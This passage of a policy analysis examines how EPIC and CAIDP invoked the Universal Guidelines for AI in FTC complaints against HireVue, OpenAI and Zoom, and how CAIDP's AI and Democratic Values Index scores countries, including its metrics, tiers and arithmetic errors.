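Rotenberg had already cited the Guidelines to the FTC in November 2019, when he led EPIC. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) concerned HireVue, whose software scored job applicants from video interviews. EPIC applied the Guidelines point by point, alleging that HireVue gave candidates no access to the factors, logic or techniques behind their scores. It also alleged that HireVue had not ensured that its assessments were accurate, reliable and valid, shown that they were free of unfair bias, or adequately weighed their benefits against their risks.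 EPIC concluded that HireVue had "violated the Universal Guidelines".

The Guidelines suit this case much better than they suit the GPT-4 case, because a hiring score is a decision about a person. EPIC still stretched them a little when it faulted HireVue for withholding its training data, which the transparency principle does not mention. Several of its allegations also amount to saying that HireVue had not proved its system sound. The Guidelines place that burden on the institution, but under the FTC Act the agency would have to prove the injury.

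EPIC argued separately that HireVue's secret analysis injured candidates by invading their privacy and causing many of them to lose job opportunities. It also argued that candidates could not opt out and that employers had other ways to assess them. The unfairness claim could therefore have succeeded even if the FTC had disregarded the Guidelines.

EPIC was also more careful than CAIDP about the Guidelines' legal status. Its case summary, *In re HireVue*, describes the OECD AI Principles as "established public policies" and the Guidelines only as "recommended standards". No government adopted the Guidelines between this complaint and the one against OpenAI, so CAIDP had no new basis for its stronger claim. But in a separate petition to the FTC, EPIC presented both texts as "widely adopted legal standards", which is wrong about the Guidelines.

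CAIDP's next complaint after OpenAI was about Zoom's use of customer data to train AI. *In the Matter of Zoom (Federal Trade Commission 2023)* (2023), CAIDP's summary of the 45-page filing of 31 August, cites the FTC Act, a 2020 consent order against Zoom, and the FTC's guidance on AI as grounds. The summary does not mention the Guidelines, which would have added little because a consent order already binds the company that agreed to it.

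EPIC filed its own complaint against OpenAI in October 2024, four years after Rotenberg left. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) names four established public policies, all with government backing: the OECD AI Principles, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI. EPIC cites the Act correctly, writing that the FTC "may consider" such policies, and addresses all three parts of the unfairness test.

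The Guidelines are not on that list, but they appear in the request for relief, where EPIC asks the FTC to make OpenAI comply with "established public policy frameworks", including the OECD AI Principles, the Guidelines and the executive order. This goes further than anything CAIDP requested, and EPIC does not quote any principle to show what compliance would involve.

Government backing can be withdrawn, however. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, less than three months after EPIC had called it established policy. The Guidelines can't be revoked this way because they were never adopted by a president.

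### What happened after the complaints

Bloomberg Law reported that the FTC confirmed it had received the HireVue complaint but declined to say more. In January 2021, HireVue announced that it would stop using facial analysis to assess candidates. EPIC (2021) pointed out that the change came a year after its complaint and that HireVue had acknowledged the public outcry. The complaint may well have contributed to the change by attracting publicity, but HireVue's decision is not evidence that the FTC accepted the complaint's legal argument.

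After CAIDP filed its complaint about OpenAI, a CAIDP representative told the FTC that "we have not even received an acknowledgement", according to CAIDP's page on the case (CAIDP, 2023). CAIDP sent a supplement with new evidence on 10 July 2023. Three days later, newspapers reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI.

CAIDP describes the FTC's investigation of OpenAI as "the investigation CAIDP requested" and says the FTC's investigation document "closely traces" the concerns in its own complaint and supplement. According to EPIC, the FTC was examining OpenAI's privacy and data practices and its products' tendency to produce false information, both of which CAIDP had raised.

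But these were also the best-known problems with ChatGPT. Italy's data protection authority had temporarily banned it, and the European consumer organisation BEUC had called for investigations too. The July supplement can hardly have caused the investigation, which reporters knew about three days later and which was almost certainly already under way. The March complaint could have been one of several causes. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the Guidelines played any part.

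In November 2023, CAIDP filed a second supplement of 37 pages and urged the FTC to move the investigation forward. The new material covered enforcement by agencies outside the United States, further problems with ChatGPT and OpenAI's failure to keep its commitments. When EPIC described the investigation eleven months later, it reported no findings or penalties.

CAIDP did not get the halt it had asked for. By October 2024 OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o and opened a store for customised chatbots, and it has released more models since.

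### The FTC's position in 2026

The FTC would now be less receptive to a complaint like CAIDP's. In July 2026 it published a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. EPIC, which opposes the statement, says it implies that companies may be engaging in deception under Section 5 when they comply with state AI laws. The FTC claims that such laws make companies "embed ideological bias" in their models. Its reasoning is apparently that customers expect accurate answers, so a company may mislead them if it alters its system's outputs to satisfy a state's rules.

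EPIC asked the FTC on 31 July to withdraw the statement. It argues that obeying a consumer protection law is not deceptive, and that only Congress can override state AI laws, which Congress has so far declined to do. The second point is strong, since a policy statement cannot repeal a state law, but the threat of enforcement could still discourage companies from obeying state laws.

The statement undermines the best part of CAIDP's 2023 strategy, which was to hold OpenAI to the FTC's own guidance. That guidance warned companies about discriminatory algorithms, but the FTC is now concerned about what states require companies to do to prevent such harms.

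The Guidelines would do little to resolve this dispute. EPIC could cite the fairness principle to defend state laws on algorithmic discrimination, but the FTC could cite the accuracy principle to support its own position. The Public Voice did not say which principle should prevail when the two conflict.

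## Do the Guidelines decide CAIDP's country ratings?

The Guidelines do not decide the ratings. CAIDP rates countries in its annual report, the Index. In the first edition, one of the twelve metrics measured support for the Guidelines, and no country scored more than half a point on it. The maximum total score was twelve. Rotenberg's list of the 2026 metrics does not mention the Guidelines, and most of the Guidelines' principles have no metric of their own.

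### How a country gets its rating

The first edition of the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020) covers the 25 largest economies and five other countries that CAIDP considered "high impact", such as Estonia and Rwanda. Researchers used public sources to write a report on each country's AI policies, and CAIDP answered the same twelve questions about every country.

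A "Yes" earns one point, a "Partly" half a point and a "No" nothing. The 12 metrics have equal weight, so the maximum score is 12. CAIDP then sorts the totals into five tiers, but its method did not set numerical cut-offs for them. In 2020 Germany was alone in Tier I with 10.5. Tier II ran from 8.5 to 9.5, Tier III from 6 to 7.5, Tier IV from 5 to 5.5, and Tier V from 2.5 to 3.5. A single "Partly" could therefore move a country from Tier IV to Tier III.

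CAIDP added up some countries' scores incorrectly. Russia's answers add up to 6, but the printed total is 5, which put Russia in Tier IV instead of Tier III. Italy's answers add up to 9.5, but the printed total is 9. This error did not change Italy's tier.

*Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026), a set of slides on the sixth edition, lists the current metrics. The table compares them with the original metrics and adds CAIDP's 2020 answers for the United States.

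| Metric | 2020 edition | 2026 slides | US in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Endorsed the OECD AI Principles | Same | Yes |
| 2 | Implementing the OECD AI Principles | Same | Partly |
| 3 | Endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights | Same | Yes |
| 4 | Implementing the Universal Declaration | Same | Yes |
| 5 | Public participation in AI policy | Same | Partly |
| 6 | AI policy documents available to the public | Same | Yes |
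| 7 | Independent oversight of AI | Independent AI agency | Partly |
| 8 | Fairness, accountability and similar goals in national policy | Public participation, again | Yes |
| 9 | Legal right to algorithmic transparency | Algorithmic transparency | Partly |
| 10 | Support for the Guidelines | Endorsed the Council of Europe AI treaty | Partly |
| 11 | Support for the Social Contract for the Age of AI | Implementing the UNESCO Recommendation | No |
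| 12 | Sponsored privacy regulators' resolutions on AI | Endorsed AI privacy guidance | No |

Rotenberg's slides list public participation twice, so one metric is missing. It is much more likely to be the old metric 8, on the goals of national policy, than support for the Guidelines, because the metrics around metric 8 have kept their subjects and numbers. The slides are still weaker evidence than the full methodology, which is in the third volume of CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2026).

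### What the Guidelines metric measured

CAIDP acknowledged in the 2020 edition that countries have no formal way to endorse the Guidelines, so it looked for policies in their spirit. It could not give any country a "Yes", but it gave a "Partly", worth half a point, to countries that had limited certain uses of AI. Thirteen of the thirty countries received a "Partly".

This test was loose because a country could earn half a point for restricting something the Guidelines do not expressly prohibit. CAIDP described the Guidelines as drawing "red lines" against the scoring of citizens, criminal sentencing and facial recognition for mass surveillance, but only the scoring ban is in the twelve principles. Criminal sentencing appears only as an example in the preamble, and none of the principles mentions facial recognition.

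The metric had little effect on the ratings. Without it, nine of the thirteen countries would have stayed within their tier's range of scores. Australia, Japan and Korea would have dropped from 8.5 to 8, in the gap between Tiers II and III. Germany would have dropped from 10.5 to 10, in the gap between Tiers I and II, but would still have had the highest score. Indonesia and Taiwan got nothing on the metric and missed Tier III by half a point, so points on it could have moved them into that tier.

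Metric 11 had the same problem. It covered the Social Contract for the Age of AI, a set of aspirations from the Boston Global Forum. The Forum's chair, Michael Dukakis, also founded the institute that then housed CAIDP. So two of the twelve metrics rewarded support for texts by people close to the Index. The slides replace those texts with an international treaty and a UNESCO recommendation, which is an improvement.

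### Do the Guidelines "figure prominently"?

Yoder and Randolph (2025) wrote in *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* that global frameworks such as the Guidelines, the OECD AI Principles and the UNESCO Recommendation "figure prominently" in CAIDP's evaluation of countries. April Yoder edited the 2025 edition, and Christabel Randolph is CAIDP's associate director.

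The statement fits the OECD and UNESCO texts, which together account for three metrics on Rotenberg's list. It is hard to reconcile with the list's lack of a metric for the Guidelines. The two sources describe different editions, so CAIDP could have dropped a Guidelines metric between 2025 and 2026.

Yoder and Randolph may instead have had the written country reports in mind. In 2020 each report ended with a short "Evaluation", which CAIDP said "does not precisely track the metrics". In the United Kingdom's evaluation, CAIDP noted that the country had not expressly supported the Guidelines, and it reprinted the Guidelines at the back of the book. The Guidelines may well influence what CAIDP's researchers look for. But readers could easily take "evaluation" to mean the rating, in which the Guidelines are not prominent.

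### Which principles have a metric

The closest match is metric 9, on algorithmic transparency. In the 2020 edition, CAIDP held that people should have access to "the logic, the factors, and the data" behind a decision about them. The Guidelines' first principle has almost the same list, with "techniques" instead of "data". But CAIDP gave a "Yes" to any country under the GDPR or the Council of Europe's updated privacy convention, and left the question of whether people could use the right in practice for a later edition.

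The old metric 8, if it is still used, matches the Guidelines' principles of fairness and accountability less closely. A government scored well on it by naming these goals in its national AI strategy, even without imposing a duty on anyone. Governments earn credit on metric 7 for independent oversight, which the Guidelines do not require, although an independent agency could help enforce their obligations.

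The other nine principles have no metric of their own:

- human determination
- identification of the responsible institution
- accuracy, reliability and validity
- data quality
- public safety
- cybersecurity
- the ban on secret profiling
- the ban on unitary scoring
- termination

Some of the Guidelines could still count indirectly. The UNESCO Recommendation opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and the 2024 revision of the OECD AI Principles calls for ways to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm. A researcher could consider these provisions when judging whether a country implements the two texts. But each provision would be a small part of an answer that covers a whole document, so a country with no rule on termination could still get full marks.

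### Why CAIDP scores signed texts

Rotenberg's slides describe the Index as relying on "objective, verifiable actions by national governments". Signing a treaty is such an action, and researchers in different countries can check it and reach the same answer. Governments cannot sign the Guidelines, so CAIDP had to guess at each government's support from its other policies.

Signed texts are also more useful for pressuring governments, because campaigners can hold governments to their own commitments. CAIDP had few such texts about AI in 2020. The UNESCO Recommendation and the first legally binding AI treaty, from the Council of Europe, came later.

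This explains why CAIDP would drop a metric for supporting the Guidelines, but not why it has no metrics for their contents. To answer metric 9, a researcher checks whether the law gives people a right to algorithmic transparency, regardless of which texts the government has signed. CAIDP could verify in the same way whether the law bans secret profiling or requires institutions to shut down systems they no longer control.

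### How the United States scored

CAIDP did not explain its answers one by one, but the 2020 edition's report on the United States makes most of the reasons clear. The United States got full marks on five questions. It had endorsed both the OECD AI Principles and the Universal Declaration, and it published its final AI policy proposals. Its executive orders and agency guidance named goals such as fairness, transparency and the rule of law. For human rights in practice, CAIDP cited a score of 86 out of 100 from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties.

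Five answers were "Partly":

- **OECD implementation:** CAIDP judged that no country had fully implemented the principles, so half a point was the most anyone could get.
- **Public participation:** federal agencies asked for comments on proposed rules, but the National Security Commission on AI tried to keep its deliberations secret until a court ruled against it.
- **Oversight:** the country had no privacy agency, and CAIDP complained that the FTC had not acted on several pending complaints about AI. These presumably included the HireVue complaint that Rotenberg had brought at EPIC.
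- **Algorithmic transparency:** there was no general federal right, but California had just enacted a law that entitled consumers to information about the logic of automated decisions.
- **The Guidelines:** the clearest limits in the report were local, such as San Francisco's ban on facial recognition by city agencies.

The US received five full marks, five half marks, and zeros for the Social Contract and the privacy regulators' resolutions. Its total of 7.5 put it in Tier III. Its half mark for the Guidelines did not affect its tier. A full mark would have raised the total to 8, still below the lowest score in Tier II, and a zero would have lowered it to 7, still within Tier III.

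The total would change much more if CAIDP replaced its metrics with the twelve principles and asked whether national law imposed each of them. On a rough count for 2020, US federal law partly covered six:

- fairness, through discrimination law
- transparency and accuracy, through credit reporting law
- public safety, through the regulation of products such as cars and medical devices
- cybersecurity, through rules for sectors such as banking and health care
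- secret profiling, through the Privacy Act, which requires federal agencies to publish notices of many of their record systems

With six half-points, the country would score 3 instead of 7.5. Another scorer might give it about a point more. Its tier might still not change, because CAIDP defines the tiers around the middle of all the countries' scores, and most other countries would lose points too.

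The US was again in Tier III in 2026. Rotenberg called this "a significant downgrade", so it must have ranked higher in between. He blamed the Trump administration for revoking President Biden's executive order on AI, rolling back transparency requirements and withdrawing from international commitments. In *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, Whitford (2026) suggested that state laws may have kept the country in the middle of the rankings.

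Earlier signatures may also have helped the US rating. The US signed the OECD AI Principles in 2019 and the Council of Europe treaty in 2024. Rotenberg says the administration has "effectively abandoned its commitments", but metrics 1 and 10 measure endorsement, and a signature stays on record until a government withdraws it.

### Scoring choices open to dispute

Four of the metrics on Rotenberg's list award points for endorsement, and together they make up a third of the possible score. In 2020 China earned three of its five points by endorsing the G20 version of the OECD AI Principles, endorsing the Universal Declaration and naming the right goals in its national policy. Rotenberg acknowledged the problem in the preface: "Endorsement is easy to measure; implementation, not so much."

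CAIDP defends its method by saying that endorsement only provides a baseline and that it scores implementation separately. China did end up in Tier IV. But in 2020, scores on the separate metric for OECD implementation hardly varied, because every country got "Partly" except Kazakhstan, which got "No". Scores for endorsing the Universal Declaration varied just as little, since every country got a full point except Saudi Arabia, which got half.

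CAIDP later began to give full marks for OECD implementation. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2023) gave them to Canada, France, Japan and Korea because they were "central to the development and implementation" of the framework. Helping to write principles does not show that a government follows them at home. The extra half point may have made no difference, but Canada, Japan and Korea were among the four top-ranked countries in that edition, according to the press release in CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2023).

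In the same edition, CAIDP tied the human rights metric to Freedom House's three categories, "Free", "Partly Free" and "Not Free". It had previously drawn on Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International too, and made the change to score countries more consistently. The change was needed, because in 2020 CAIDP gave Rwanda a full point for human rights and China half a point, although Freedom House rated both "Not Free". But the Universal Declaration also covers economic and social rights such as health care and education, which Freedom House mostly does not rate. The three categories are also crude and do not concern AI.

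Consistency matters more as the Index grows. It went from 30 countries to 50, then 75, then 80, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), and reached 90 in 2026. The first edition had about two dozen volunteer researchers, while the 2026 edition had 1,483 contributors and runs to 1,739 pages. With so many contributors, simple questions about signatures are easier to score uniformly than questions about how a law works in practice.

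It is also unclear whether CAIDP still rates countries only by adding up points. According to Rotenberg's slides, countries that exclude civil society "cannot achieve Tier I status". Under the 2020 method, a country with a zero for public participation could score 11. Either CAIDP has since added a condition for Tier I or the slide overstates the importance of that metric.

Outside comment has been mostly favourable, but not all of it is independent. World Privacy Forum's *WPF commends CAIDP's AI and Democratic Values Index* praised the 50-country edition, and the forum's founder, Pam Dixon, had been on the first edition's research team. Reviewers offered more useful criticism, which CAIDP acknowledged in 2023. They wanted a more detailed assessment of human rights, and CAIDP also received suggestions to cover AI in immigration and criminal justice more fully. It promised to address these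 topics in the next edition.

### What CAIDP recommends to governments

CAIDP also uses the Index to advise governments, and the Guidelines are easier to recognize in that advice. The 2020 recommendations included a halt to facial recognition for mass surveillance. The edition published in 2023 added calls to curtail lethal autonomous weapons and agree on a binding AI convention, but neither set of recommendations mentioned the Guidelines' termination obligation.

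The 2025 edition's seven recommendations overlap with the Guidelines. One calls for "Human oversight of AI systems across the lifecycle, including a Termination Obligation", which is the Guidelines' name for principle 12. Another calls for algorithmic transparency, including the ability to contest adverse outcomes. A third calls for bans on AI systems that undermine human rights and democratic values, but does not name secret profiling or unitary scoring, which the Guidelines prohibit. Yoder and Randolph listed the same demands among CAIDP's advocacy aims that year.

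The Guidelines place the duty to terminate a system on the institution responsible for it. A government that followed CAIDP's advice would have to write this duty into law and decide when it begins, which the recommendation leaves open. It would not earn a point specifically for doing so under any of the metrics on Rotenberg's list.
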